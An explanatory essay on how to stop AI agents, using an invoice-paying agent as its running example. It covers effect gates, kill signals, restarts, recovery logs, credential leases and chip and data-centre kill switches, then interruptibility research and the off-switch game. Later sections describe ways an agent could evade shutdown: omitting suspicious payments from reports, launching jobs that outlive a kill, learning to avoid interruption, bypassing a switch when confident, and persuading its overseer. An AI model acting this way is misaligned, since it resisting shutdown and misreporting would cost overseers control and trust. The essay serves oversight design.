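In Khan's tests, SoundGate blocked every failure it was meant to prevent on all six frameworks, and none of the 1,200 live runs leaked when their effects went through it. Connecting a tool to the gate takes 22 lines of code in Python and 42 in JavaScript. To see whether the gate interferes with ordinary work, Khan also ran 20 τ-bench conversations with immediate approval. The gate let all 20 requested changes through and added about a millisecond to each, in conversations that lasted more than half a minute. Saving each decision to disk so that it survives a crash takes roughly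 7 to 11 milliseconds.

Each payment needs its own key, which stays the same across attempts. If the harness generates a new key for each attempt, the gate can't detect a duplicate and the double payment returns. If two different payments share a key, the gate blocks the second. An invoice number is a good key, but the combination of supplier and amount is not, because it could be the same for two genuine invoices.

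The gate also stores keys separately for each run. If the operator cancels the invoice agent and starts a new run the next morning, the gate will release a payment for the same invoice again. Within a run, the gate can block a payment that was never sent. If the connection fails after the gate releases a payment but before the tool sends it, the gate treats a retry with the same key as a duplicate, and the supplier gets nothing until somebody looks into it. A missed payment is usually easier to correct than a double one, but neither the gate nor the agent can determine which has happened without checking with the bank.

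### The condition: every effect must go through

The gate's guarantee holds only if no effect can bypass it, a condition that security engineers call complete mediation. Developers can easily violate this condition by accident. If somebody adds a tool for urgent transfers and forgets the 22 lines, the tool will make payments without going through the gate. Khan provides a program that searches the code for such tools, but it misses indirect calls and code inside third-party libraries.

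The operating system can enforce the condition more strictly. On Linux, Khan restricted the tools' network access so that they could connect only to the gate. A forgotten tool then fails with an error the first time it tries to reach the bank, instead of paying silently. Khan also used further Linux restrictions to stop tools from affecting the world through shared files or memory.

SoundGate only approves or denies requests, and the tool itself then performs the action. If the tool can connect only to the gate, it can't reach the bank even after the gate approves a real payment, so another program would have to send it. Khan's isolated tests didn't need this program because they had no outside service to contact.

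A single tool call can also have many effects. A coding agent's shell command may delete files, install a program and send data to a server. A gate around the command can only allow or block the whole command.

Khan checked the gate's rules more thoroughly than most software of this kind is checked. A model checker searched up to 74.8 million possible states without finding a violation, and a separate proof covers any number of runs and effects. The model checker also exposed a second bug, in which a late rejection could leave the same payment listed as both released and rejected. To check that the actual program matched the model, Khan ran both through 12 million random operations and found no difference in their results. The proof covers only the rules for granting permission, not the operating system, the code that connects the tools, or the assumption that every effect goes through the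 gate first.

If the gate is down, the tools must not act, so a fault in the gate stops all payments. This is usually right for payments, but it would be a poor choice if the agent's next action were needed to prevent damage.

### The loop carries on

Cancelling a run at the gate doesn't end the agent loop. The connecting code returns the refusal as an ordinary tool result, so the model can react to it as it would to the error from a revoked credential. It may give up and end the run, or it may try one invoice after another, each refused, until it reaches a turn limit. Until the loop ends, model calls continue to cost money, and the agent can still read the company's records because the gate doesn't control lookups.

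A gate therefore differs from both a loop exit and a kill. It doesn't depend on the loop reaching a particular line, as the flag at line 3 does, so it keeps blocking a payment even if the harness is stuck in an endless retry. It also leaves the harness running, which a forced kill does not, so the cleanup at line 10 can still save the record.

But the gate can also leave an invoice half processed. Suppose it allows a payment and the operator cancels the run a moment later. The payment still goes through, because the gate can't recall a request it has already allowed. When the agent then tries to mark the invoice as paid, the gate blocks it because the run is on the cancelled list, so the books still show the invoice as unpaid. A cleanup routine that tried to correct the books through the same gate would also be blocked.

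The developer can avoid this by submitting the payment and the entry as one effect, with one key and one decision. Once the gate releases the pair, a cancellation can no longer stop it between the two calls, although a crash still can. The operator has to accept that the pair will finish even if a cancellation arrives in the meantime.

After that, the cancelled run can't make any more payments, but the agent is still running. To stop the agent, the operator has to set the flag at line 3 or kill the process.

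## What does killing the agent from outside guarantee, and what does it leave behind?

Killing the harness's process works even if the harness is stuck in a retry or has swallowed every earlier stop. If the harness is process 4120 on a Linux machine, the operator has two commands to choose from:

```
kill 4120        # sends SIGTERM, which the program may handle
kill -9 4120     # sends SIGKILL, which it can't
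```

The result of SIGTERM depends on the harness's author, who can register a handler, a function that runs when the signal arrives:

```
def on_sigterm(signum, frame):
    global stop
    stop = True

signal.signal(signal.SIGTERM, on_sigterm)
```

The check at line 3 then reads `stop`, and the agent leaves its loop normally. If the author registers no handler, SIGTERM usually ends the process as abruptly as SIGKILL, and Python runs neither the `finally` blocks nor line 10. But in a container, the isolated package in which companies often run such programs, the harness is often process 1. Linux doesn't apply SIGTERM's default action to process 1, so without a handler the agent keeps running.

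According to the Linux manual, SIGSTOP is the only signal besides SIGKILL that a program can't catch, block or ignore. It freezes a process but keeps its memory. An operator who isn't sure what the agent is doing can freeze it, look at its record, and then either resume it or kill it. However, when somebody stops a service through systemd, which manages background programs on most Linux systems, systemd sends SIGTERM and then a signal that wakes frozen processes so that they can shut down cleanly. A frozen agent that handles SIGTERM would then start running again.

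### What SIGKILL doesn't reach

Once SIGKILL takes effect, usually almost immediately, the process executes no more of its own instructions. But if the process is waiting inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, for something like a failed network drive, Linux may not interrupt the wait. In that case, the process dies only when the wait ends, which may take a reboot. Systemd reports such processes as "still around after final SIGKILL". The agent can't request a new payment in this state, but it keeps its locks, and a write it has already handed to the kernel may still go through.

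The signal also does not reach the harness's child processes, so a long shell command started by the agent can keep running after the harness dies. Systemd avoids this by placing a service and its descendants in a control group and, by default, killing the whole group. According to the Linux manual's *systemd.kill(5)*, an administrator can restrict the kill to the main process, but the other processes may then "remain running even while their service is considered stopped". Even the default does not stop work that the agent has handed to another service, such as a job it has added to the machine's scheduler.

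A supervisor may restart the agent after it is killed. Arch Linux's *systemd.service(5)* recommends `Restart=on-failure` for long-running services. Under that setting, systemd treats a manual SIGKILL as a failure and restarts the program, by default after a tenth of a second. It treats a manual SIGTERM as a clean exit and leaves the program stopped. The operator can avoid the restart by using `systemctl stop`.

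Kubernetes, which runs containers on many machines, has a similar problem. It groups containers into pods, and a controller can keep a set number of pods running. If the operator deletes the invoice agent's pod, the controller starts another, so the operator has to set the number to zero first. According to Kubernetes' *Pod Lifecycle*, the controller stops counting a pod as soon as it begins to shut down. The replacement may therefore start while the old agent is still finishing, and both may pay the same invoice. Forcing the deletion gives even less assurance that the agent has stopped, because Kubernetes removes the pod from its records without waiting for confirmation. If the machine has lost its connection to the rest of the system, the agent may still be running there.

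### A payment sent twice

A request that has already reached the bank is also out of the signal's reach. Without the model, the invoice agent's work comes down to this:

```
for invoice in books.unpaid():
    bank.send(invoice)
    books.mark_paid(invoice)
```

Suppose SIGKILL arrives between the two calls for invoice 4711, and somebody restarts the agent the next morning:

| Event | Total sent to the supplier | Invoice 4711 in the books |
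|---|---|---|
| The bank accepts the payment | €1,800 | Unpaid |
| SIGKILL ends the agent | €1,800 | Unpaid |
| The new run lists the unpaid invoices | €1,800 | Unpaid |
| The new run sends the payment | €3,600 | Unpaid |
| The new run updates the books | €3,600 | Paid |

The books now look correct, so nobody will notice the second payment until they compare the books with the bank statement. Marking the invoice as paid before sending the payment doesn't help, because a kill between the two calls would then leave an unpaid invoice marked as paid.

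A kill at a random moment is as likely as an exception to interrupt an invoice in progress, and no shield in the harness can delay it. A database transaction makes several changes take effect together or not at all, but it can't cover both the bank and the books because they are separate databases. The agent therefore needs a way to repair a partly processed invoice afterwards.

The usual repair starts with a log that the agent writes before it acts. The agent also sends the bank an idempotency key, like the one it would give an effect gate. If the bank receives a second request with the same key, it returns the first result and moves no money.

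```
def pay(invoice):
    key = "invoice-" + invoice.number
    log.write("start", key, invoice)
    log.flush()
    bank.send(invoice, key)
    books.mark_paid(invoice)
    log.write("done", key)

def recover():
    for key, invoice in log.started_but_not_done():
        bank.send(invoice, key)
        books.mark_paid(invoice)
        log.write("done", key)
```

The agent calls `recover()` every time it starts, before it looks for unpaid invoices. The `flush` line forces the log entry onto the disk. SIGKILL destroys only what is in the program's own memory, but a power cut also destroys any data the operating system has not yet written to disk.

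| When the kill arrives | What the new run finds in the log | What recovery does |
|---|---|---|
| Before the log entry is on disk | Nothing | Nothing, and the new run pays the invoice normally |
| After the log entry, before the bank has the request | A start without an end | Pays the invoice for the first time |
| After the bank accepts, before the books change | A start without an end | Repeats the request without effect, then updates the books |
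| After the books change, before the last log entry | A start without an end | Repeats both steps without effect |

In every case the supplier receives €1,800 once and the books record it. This requires both the log and the key. The log records that the agent started a payment, but not whether the bank received it. The key prevents the agent from paying twice if it retries the invoice, but without the log it would retry only by chance.

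As with the gate, the key has to come from the invoice, because a tool call's identifier changes after a restart. Banks may keep keys for only a limited time, so an agent that restarts after a long break should look up the old payment before repeating it. If the bank offers neither keys nor a lookup, a person will have to check the bank statement for the payment.

Recovery after an emergency stop needs more care than this. In the second row of the table, `recover()` sends a payment that had never left the company. That is correct after a power cut, but if the operator killed the agent to prevent that payment, the restart sends it anyway. The operator's stop command should therefore save a note on disk before it sends the kill signal. When the new run finds the note, it should look up each unfinished payment at the bank, record the ones that went through, and leave the others for a person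 to decide. A request may still be in transit during the lookup, so it's worth checking again before declaring a payment unsent.

### Software that only crashes

A program that needs good recovery code anyway may not need a separate way to shut down. In *Crash-Only Software*, Candea and Fox (2003) proposed building internet services that stop only by crashing and start only by recovering.

No one can build a system that never crashes, they argued, so every program must be at least as ready for a crash as for a clean shutdown. Programmers often add the clean shutdown for speed. Many Unix file systems, for instance, held some changes in memory to avoid slow disk writes, and a crash then left the disk inconsistent. Candea and Fox thought this a poor trade for services that have to stay available, because it makes normal running faster at the expense of recovery. In an informal comparison, they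 also found that a crash and restart took less time than a clean one:

| System | Clean restart | Restart after a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Red Hat 8 | 104 s | 75 s |
| JBoss 3.0 application server | 47 s | 39 s |
| Windows XP | 61 s | 48 s |

No important data was lost. The tests were too casual to prove much about speed, but they show that a clean shutdown also takes time.

"Crash-Only Software" puts the off-switch entirely outside the component it stops. The switch, such as `kill -9` or powering off the physical or virtual machine, runs none of the component's code and doesn't depend on that code being correct. The paper also argues that recovery code becomes more reliable because it runs at every start. In an ordinary program, recovery code runs only after a rare failure, so a bug in it can go unnoticed until the program needs to recover.

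An agent harness suits this design better than one might expect. The model keeps nothing between calls, since line 5 sends it the whole text each time. Most of what the run needs is therefore in `messages`, and the harness can save each entry as it arrives instead of waiting for line 10. The cleanup then moves from the end of the program to the beginning:

```
messages = load_saved_record()
recover()
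while True:
    ...
```

Running recovery at startup largely answers the objection that a kill skips the cleanup, because the next start does it. An operator who kills the agent for good still has to run the recovery once, without starting the control loop.

Easy recovery also makes it reasonable to stop an agent on weaker evidence. Candea and Fox were willing to crash a component on suspicion, since leaving it running could do more harm than restarting a healthy one. The operator of a crash-only invoice agent could likewise kill it at the first odd payment and investigate afterwards. Operators would hesitate if each kill meant an afternoon on the phone to the bank.

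When Candea and Fox deliberately caused faults, their early prototype completed 78% more requests than a version without such restarts. That is good evidence for quick restarts in a web service, but agents don't meet the conditions they set. They considered systems within one data centre and under one administration, whereas the invoice agent's bank belongs to somebody else. They also assumed short tasks and requests that are mostly safe to repeat. For requests that aren't, they suggested undoing the action, compensating for it or tolerating the inconsistency. The company can ask a supplier for a refund, but it can't take back a confidential file that an agent has emailed. Their design also doesn't handle components that keep running and produce wrong results. If an agent is paying fraudulent invoices, a kill can stop it, but recovery will leave the fraudulent payments in place.

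### Why Erlang can afford a kill

Java withdrew `Thread.stop` because it exposed half-changed data to other threads. Erlang, a language Ericsson engineers created for telephone exchanges, still has a more drastic command, `exit(Pid, kill)`, which ends a process even if that process has chosen to receive ordinary exit signals as messages and keep running.

Erlang can let one process kill another because its processes share no ordinary memory. They communicate by sending messages, and each works on its own data. When a process dies halfway through a change, its half-changed data disappears with it, so no other process can read it. Processes linked to the dead one receive a signal that it was killed, and a supervisor process can then start a fresh copy.

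Operating-system processes normally have separate memory too, so SIGKILL is closer to Erlang's kill than to `Thread.stop` if each agent runs in its own process. If a company runs fifty agents as threads or tasks in one process, it must choose between killing one agent alone, which can leave shared data inconsistent as `Thread.stop` does in Java, and killing the whole process, which also stops the other forty-nine.

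Erlang's separate memory prevents a kill from corrupting the memory of other processes, but it doesn't protect the books. They are outside the process and other programs read them, so they are like the shared data in the Java example. The invoice agent would still need its log and its key.

### Ask, wait, kill

In practice, most systems combine the two signals. They send SIGTERM, give the program a grace period in which to finish, and then send SIGKILL to whatever remains. The defaults differ:

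| | systemd | Kubernetes |
|---|---|---|
| Request | SIGTERM | SIGTERM |
| Default grace period | 90 s | 30 s |
| Forced stop | SIGKILL | SIGKILL |
| What can lengthen the wait | The service can ask for more time | A restart of the local management program begins the full period again |

The systemd figure comes from the Linux manual's *systemd-system.conf(5)*. Both defaults are guesses about programs in general. If the harness needs at most *D* seconds to reach its stop check and *C* seconds to clean up, the grace period *G* should satisfy

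*G* ≥ *D* + *C*

If the invoice agent checks for a shutdown request only at line 3, it may take 26 seconds to reach that check, which leaves 4 seconds of Kubernetes' 30-second grace period for cleanup. If it checks before each invoice, it takes at most 6 seconds. But if the bank is slow and each tool call may take 30 seconds, even the second version can take 60, in which case Kubernetes will kill it in the middle of an invoice. The grace period makes that less likely but doesn't rule it out, so the agent still needs the log and the key.

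A long grace period helps a healthy agent but also gives a faulty one more time to act. Suppose the harness's SIGTERM handler sets a flag, but a bug stops the harness from ever checking it. At five invoices every 26 seconds, the agent would pay about 17 more, worth some €31,000, during systemd's 90-second grace period, compared with about six in 30 seconds. An operator with an effect gate could refuse new payments as soon as the grace period begins and still let the agent finish its bookkeeping.

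McVittie, an engineer, cut the time systemd waits before killing a program from 90 seconds to 10 for the embedded Linux system Apertis, and called the new figure an arbitrary trade-off. Programs may die before they have saved their data if the wait is too short, but a long wait delays the user who is uninstalling an app. He added that one had better hope the programs write their files in a crash-safe way. Candea and Fox state the same condition more strongly.

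A service that reports its status to systemd can extend systemd's grace period by requesting more time to stop. According to Arch Linux, systemd keeps waiting as long as the service repeats the request on time. This is sensible for a database that is writing out a large file, but it also lets an agent's harness code postpone a kill that was supposed to be independent of it. An operator who needs a hard deadline should enforce it with a separate timer.

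### Permission that runs out

Somebody has to send a signal to trigger any of these stops, whereas a watchdog is a timer that acts when an expected message doesn't arrive. systemd has a watchdog, which is off by default. When it is on, the harness must regularly tell systemd that it is still running. If too much time passes between messages, systemd ends the process and, with the usual restart setting, starts a new one.

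If the harness sends its reports to the watchdog from the agent loop, the watchdog detects a payment call that never returns, but it also kills an agent that is waiting for a legitimate ten-minute job. If a separate thread sends the reports, they may continue long after the loop has frozen. Candea and Fox preferred to measure progress outside the component, for example by counting its database writes, because they trusted a component's own counters less.

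Something has to monitor systemd as well. Many servers have a hardware timer that restarts the whole machine unless systemd contacts it in time, but this is also off by default, according to the Linux manual.

A watchdog detects when an agent stops reporting, so it would not have helped Summer Yue. Her agent was deleting email at full speed and would have reported on time. To be stoppable when it is active but wrong, an agent has to get its permission to act from outside. That permission can be a lease, which expires unless someone renews it. Candea and Fox wanted leases on every resource in their systems, including processor time, and ruled out leases that never expire.

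For the invoice agent, the lease could be a bank credential that lasts five minutes, which a separate program in the accounts office keeps renewing until someone objects. The office can stop the payments by letting the credential expire, without reaching the agent or knowing which machine it is on. The bank must check the expiry time, because if the harness checks it, stopping the payments still depends on the harness, as it would with a stop flag.

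A shorter lease stops the agent faster but makes it more fragile. With a five-minute lease, the agent can process up to about 58 more invoices, worth about €104,000, after the last renewal. A one-minute lease reduces that to about 12 invoices, but any fault that interrupts renewals for more than a minute then stops a healthy agent too. If the lease expires between the payment and the bookkeeping, the invoice is left paid but not recorded, unless the bookkeeping credential lasts a little longer.

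### From one process to a whole data centre

An operator who can't kill the process, or doesn't trust the machine it runs on, has to act further out. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, a guide from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describe switches at several "intervention levels", from software to physical infrastructure. Each level has an owner with the technical control to carry out the stop, who may be neither the developer nor the owner of the AI system. Applied to the invoice agent, the idea looks like this:

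| Level | Who can act | What the stop reaches | What else it may stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | Whoever runs the machine | The harness and its local children | Little, apart from the current invoice |
| Credentials | The company or the bank | Every action that needs the credential, on any machine | Other programs that use the same credential |
| Network | The company or its network provider | Traffic to or from the blocked address | Other programs at that address |
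| Chip | The operator of the model's servers | Model calls running on that chip | Other customers' calls on the same chip |
| Data centre | Its operator | Everything in the building | Every customer's work |

A kill switch further from the agent isn't necessarily more reliable. If the model's provider disconnects one chip, the provider's software will probably send the agent's next request to another. A network block prevents payments, but an agent that is deleting files on its own machine can continue until it next needs the model.

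Blocking credentials is often the most useful way to stop an agent that acts through other companies' services. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells Agent Kill Switch, which blocks an agent's credentials. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that an operator can use it on a single request, a session, an agent or a company's whole account. The vendor promises that the stop order holds "even if the agent tries to evade it". That is plausible for credentials the product controls, but it wouldn't cover a password the agent had found in somebody's email.

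The less precisely a stop can be targeted, the more it disrupts beyond its target. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. As Perez recounts, Anthropic couldn't separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Every agent built on Fable 5 had to change models or wait until it returned worldwide on 1 July, nearly three weeks later.

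A kill switch can be even further from the agent, in the chip itself. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) includes chip kill switches among the controls that data centres could use, along with limits on the connections between chips. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposed a detailed design based on the lease, in which chips stop unless they receive a new licence. The design doesn't rely on an "off" signal because such a signal is unreliable if nobody knows where a chip is or if its owner has shielded it and disconnected it from the internet.

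Each chip would contain thousands of small circuits called security blocks, and each block would work as follows:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero.
2. The block generates a random number and sends it out to whoever authorises the chip's use.
3. The authoriser signs a licence for that number with a secret key.
4. The block checks the signature and raises its allowance. An old licence is useless, because it was made for a different number.
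5. Each operation that the block controls reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops doing its part of the chip's work.

The blocks perform essential steps such as addition or routing data, so a thief would have to defeat most of them without breaking the chip. Petrie estimates that a block needs about 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would take up roughly 0.5% of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip with 80 billion transistors.

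The design is meant to stop large-scale unauthorised use, of 10,000 chips or more, and would be a slow way to stop one agent. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that a network failure doesn't shut down legitimate users, but an agent could keep working until its chips' licences ran out. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, whom Hall quotes in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, suggests a message every minute, which would stop an agent much sooner but would let a brief outage halt a data centre. Anybody who stole the authoriser's key could license any chip that accepts it, and if every copy of the key were destroyed, those chips would stop for good. The switch also has to be in the chip from the start. New designs take years to build, and replacing the chips already in use takes longer.

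A data centre's owner can cut its power far more easily than the government can. Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND told Hall that a local cut-off is "probably technically trivial", since one can unplug a cable, but that a global one would be almost impossible. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) concluded that if the owner refused, neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut the power quickly. The realistic route would be through the courts.

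Cutting the grid connection might not work. Colgan and colleagues describe two recent events in which data centres lost their connection but kept running on backup power. Officials would also have to find the building the agent was in. Colgan and colleagues think a power cut would be most wanted for a moderately dangerous system on identifiable hardware, and even then they consider the grid a weak backstop. If copies of the agent are already running elsewhere, stopping them may require several broad switches at once, and the switches' different owners would have to coordinate.

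## Can an agent avoid a stop that its loop cannot intercept?

An agent can avoid such a stop if it acts before anyone uses it. SIGKILL ends the invoice agent's process whatever its code contains, but somebody first has to decide to send it. That decision depends on what the agent has done and reported. If the agent leaves an odd payment out of its report, it makes a kill less likely without touching the kill switch.

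*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) describes shutdown with a small causal model. The agent first makes a decision that can affect whether a person asks for a shutdown. It then decides whether to obey, and the shutdown either happens or doesn't. A forced kill takes away the agent's decision to obey, but the agent still makes the earlier decision. The paper counts a system as shut down only when any subagents have stopped too, so if the agent decided early on to start a job on another machine, part of the system can keep running after the kill.

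*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) summarises a high standard for an agent that people can safely shut down. The agent must always shut down on request, it must make sure that the request comes whenever carrying on would do more harm than good, and shutting it down must never be harmful. A reliable kill switch meets only the first condition. The second depends on honest reports from the agent, and stopping the agent after it has paid an invoice but before it has booked the payment violates the third.

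An agent can come to influence the decision by learning from past interruptions or by working out in advance what a shutdown would do to its task. Neither requires anything like a survival instinct. (An agent can also miss or ignore a stop message with no motive at all, but a forced kill deals with that.)

### What a robot learns from the rain

In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually favours the actions that bring more reward. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. Half the time it rains, and then a person shuts the robot down and carries it indoors, so it earns nothing. Ignoring travel time, a trip outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, which is less than the robot earns by sorting. The off switch works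 every time, but the robot learns to avoid being shut down by staying inside, even though its designers gave the larger reward for the work outside.

Staying indoors is harmless, but a robot could learn to disable the switch through the same process. It could also learn to seek interruptions if they brought more reward than working did.

*Enter the Matrix* (2017) mentions one remedy, which is to turn off learning whenever somebody presses the button. But Orseau and Armstrong warn that removing interrupted episodes from the training data is likely to introduce its own bias. For instance, the warehouse robot would learn about trips outside only from dry days.

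They propose instead to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own behaviour. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. With interruptions, the robot follows a mixture of two policies:

*P*(action) = *θI* · *π*ᵢₙₜ(action) + (1 − *θI*) · *π*(action)

Here *π* is the robot's ordinary policy and *π*ᵢₙₜ is what it does during an interruption, such as standing still. *I* is 1 when the situation calls for an interruption, for example because a person has pressed the button, and 0 otherwise. *θ* is the probability that the interruption then takes effect. The robot's records look as if it had chosen to stand still.

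An agent is safely interruptible if its ordinary policy still ends up as good as the best policy for the uninterrupted task:

*V*\*ₜ − *V*ₜ → 0 as *t* → ∞

*V*\*ₜ is the reward that the best policy could expect from step *t* onwards if nobody ever interrupted it again, and *V*ₜ is the same for the policy the agent has learned. Both start from the interrupted agent's actual history. The definition requires this condition to hold for every pattern of interruptions and every interruption policy, with some schedule on which *θ* rises to 1. Such an agent acts as if each interruption were the last, so it has no reason to avoid the next one or cause it.

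### One interruption under three rules

Whether an agent has this property can depend on a single term in its learning rule. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard methods, both keep a table *Q* that estimates how much reward will follow if the robot takes action *a* in situation *s*. After each step, they move the estimate part of the way towards what the robot has just experienced:

```
Q-learning:  Q(s,a) = (1 - α)·Q(s,a) + α·(r + γ·max Q(s',·))
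Sarsa:       Q(s,a) = (1 - α)·Q(s,a) + α·(r + γ·Q(s',a'))
```

The reward is *r*, the new situation is *s'*, and *a'* is the action the robot takes there. The learning rate *α* determines how far the estimate moves, and *γ* makes later rewards count for less. Q-learning uses the value of the best action available in the new situation, whereas Sarsa uses the value of the action the robot actually takes next, even if an interruption forced it. Orseau and Armstrong fix Sarsa by having it use an action drawn from the robot's ordinary policy, even when an interruption is keeping the robot still.

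Suppose *α* is 0.5, *γ* is 0.9, and a round ends after one sorted box or one trip outside. In the robot's table, going outside currently has a value of 0.8 and sorting has a value of 0.6. Once the robot is outside, carrying a box is worth 1 and standing still is worth 0. The robot goes outside, which brings no reward in itself, and a person presses the button.

| Rule | Value it uses for the next step | New estimate for going outside | Better choice next time |
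|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 1, for carrying a box | 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.85 | Go outside |
| Sarsa | 0, for standing still | 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0 = 0.40 | Sort boxes |
| Repaired Sarsa | 1, for carrying a box | 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.85 | Go outside |

One interruption is enough to change Sarsa's choice. If interruptions stop half of all trips, its estimate for going outside eventually averages about 0.45, while the other two rules' estimates settle near 0.9.

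Sarsa's estimate of 0.45 for a trip outside is correct. Orseau and Armstrong give another example in which the agent can get a reward of 0.9 at every step in a place where nobody interrupts it, or 1 at every step by going through a place where people can. With *γ* at 0.5, the first choice has a total value of 1.8. The second has a value of 2 without interruptions, but at most 1.75 if interruptions succeed at least half the time. An agent that predicts its interruptions correctly will therefore choose the lower reward and never go where anyone can interrupt it. Q-learning is safely interruptible because its predictions don't include the interruptions.

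### Where the proof stops

The proof for Q-learning assumes a finite number of situations, each reachable from every other, and that what happens next depends only on the current situation and action. Rewards must be bounded, the learning rate must shrink at a suitable pace, and the agent must try every action in every situation infinitely often. An invoice agent can't do this, because it can't return to the situation before a payment and nobody would let it repeatedly pay the wrong suppliers to learn from the results. Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the designers have chosen the right rewards for the task.

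The robot needs to try every action, but if people interrupt it every time it reaches a certain situation, and every interruption succeeds, it never finds out what its other actions would do there. The proof therefore keeps *θ*, the probability that an interruption succeeds, below 1 during learning. One schedule that works is *θ* = 1 − *c*/√*n*, where *n* counts the robot's visits to the situation. With *c* at 1, the robot has a one-in-ten chance of ignoring a press of the stop button on its hundredth visit, and a one-in-a-hundred chance on its ten-thousandth. Those odds may be acceptable for a robot in a test hall, but they are too high for an emergency stop.

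Q-learning's protection also depends on how the interruption is recorded. In the example above, the records show that the robot stood still. If the person had instead cut the power while the robot was carrying a box, the records would show that carrying a box earned no reward, and Q-learning would lower its estimate for that action from 1 to 0.5. The value of going outside would later fall towards 0.45, as it does under Sarsa. A forced kill during training has this effect unless the training software marks the step as forced. An uncatchable stop is therefore more dangerous to learn from, because the agent's own code is no longer running to record what happened.

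Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether policy-search methods can easily be made safely interruptible. These methods adjust the policy directly, making the actions in well-rewarded runs more probable, and developers commonly use them to train language models. Suppose a developer rewards the invoice agent for each invoice it pays, and a supervisor kills any run in which the agent reports a suspicious invoice. The killed runs earn less, so training makes the actions in them less probable, including the report. The agent learns not to report suspicious invoices, even if it has never read about a kill switch. The developer could add a reward to make up for the lost part of each killed run, as Armstrong proposed in 2015, but would have to estimate what the run would have earned.

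*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the theory of safe interruptibility to several agents that learn together, where interruptions may change the joint policy that the group learns. Orseau and Armstrong prove a weaker version of safe interruptibility for an idealised agent that learns to act well in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. No computer could run that agent, but it is a counterexample to the idea that a sufficiently intelligent learner must come to resist interruption.

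An agent that acts as if nobody will interrupt it again also has no reason to prepare for an interruption. Orseau and Armstrong describe a robot that is stopped every night at two o'clock and whose owners would want it to finish or secure its work beforehand. They write that this "may require a completely different solution". Similarly, if the invoice agent learns to disregard stops, the harness has to make sure that no stop leaves an invoice half done.

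### The off-switch game

A planning agent needs no experience of being stopped. If its goal is to pay invoices and it predicts that a shutdown would leave some unpaid, plans that avoid the shutdown score higher. The computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it this way: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." (Words like "goal" and "prefer" describe which actions such an agent selects and imply nothing about feelings.)

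Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, looked for conditions under which an agent would leave its switch alone. In their game, the agent tries to benefit a person but doesn't know exactly how much an action is worth to that person. If the action's value is *U*, the agent has three moves:

| The agent's move | The person's response | Value to the person |
|---|---|---|
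| Act at once and bypass the switch | None possible | *U* |
| Propose the action and wait | Allow it or switch the agent off | *U* or 0 |
| Switch itself off | None needed | 0 |

Suppose the invoice agent is considering a payment that has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the company and a 40% chance of being a fraud that costs it 8. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 8 = 2.8 on average. If the agent waits for a person who always judges correctly, the good payment goes through and the fraud doesn't, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. Leaving the switch alone is therefore worth 3.2 more, which is the average fraud loss the person prevents.

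This depends on the person's judgement and on how unsure the agent is. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, waiting is worth 6 − 9.2*e*, which beats acting if *e* is below about 35%. If the agent is 95% sure that the payment is good, acting is worth 9.1 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 9.9*e*, so bypassing the switch is better once the error rate is just over 4%. If the agent is certain, any chance of error makes bypassing the switch better. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this is sometimes right. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

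Their own model assumes that people err mostly when little is at stake. If the agent's beliefs about *U* follow a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², the advantage of waiting over the next-best move is

Δ = *σ*² · E[*π*′] − |*μ*| · Pr(*C*)

Here *π*′ measures how sharply the person's willingness to allow the action rises with its value, and Pr(*C*) is the chance that the person overrules the agent's best guess. The first term grows as the agent becomes less certain of the action's value, and the second gets more weight when the agent strongly expects the action to be good or bad.

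A designer can't make the agent as uncertain as possible, because it would then propose poor actions and be of little use. The loss grows with the number of actions the agent can choose from. The game also assumes that the agent can learn about *U* only from the person's decision. If it has other sources, it may do better by disabling the switch, learning what it needs from them and then deciding.

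For waiting to be worthwhile, the stop must also carry information about the payment. A watchdog or an expiring lease may stop the agent for unrelated reasons. If half of all waits ended in such a random shutdown and the rest in approval, waiting would be worth 1.4 in the first example, compared with 2.8 for acting at once.

Wängberg and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, studied a version in which chance determines whether the person is rational. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, object that the irrational person in that version is unrealistic because they try to make things as bad as possible. They prove that, even with a person who makes more ordinary mistakes, an agent will stay under supervision only if it explicitly models its uncertainty about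 what the person wants. They also found a problem in how developers usually collect preferences for training language models. People have to pick one of two answers, even if they can't rank them. They may then choose differently the next time, and an agent that learns from their choices will underestimate how reliable their judgment is.

### An option removed, a preference kept

A switch that the agent's loop cannot intercept removes the option in the first row of the table. For the agent that is 95% sure of its payment, with a person who errs 10% of the time, acting at once is worth 9.1 and waiting is worth 8.51. The agent would therefore bypass the switch if it could, but it waits because it can't.

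The agent still ranks the outcomes the same way, however. If it can persuade the person to approve everything, waiting also becomes worth 9.1, even though the switch still works. The game leaves out such persuasion, but a language model writes the text that the person uses to decide. A company can reduce this risk by letting the person check payments against the bank's records instead of relying on the agent's account of them.

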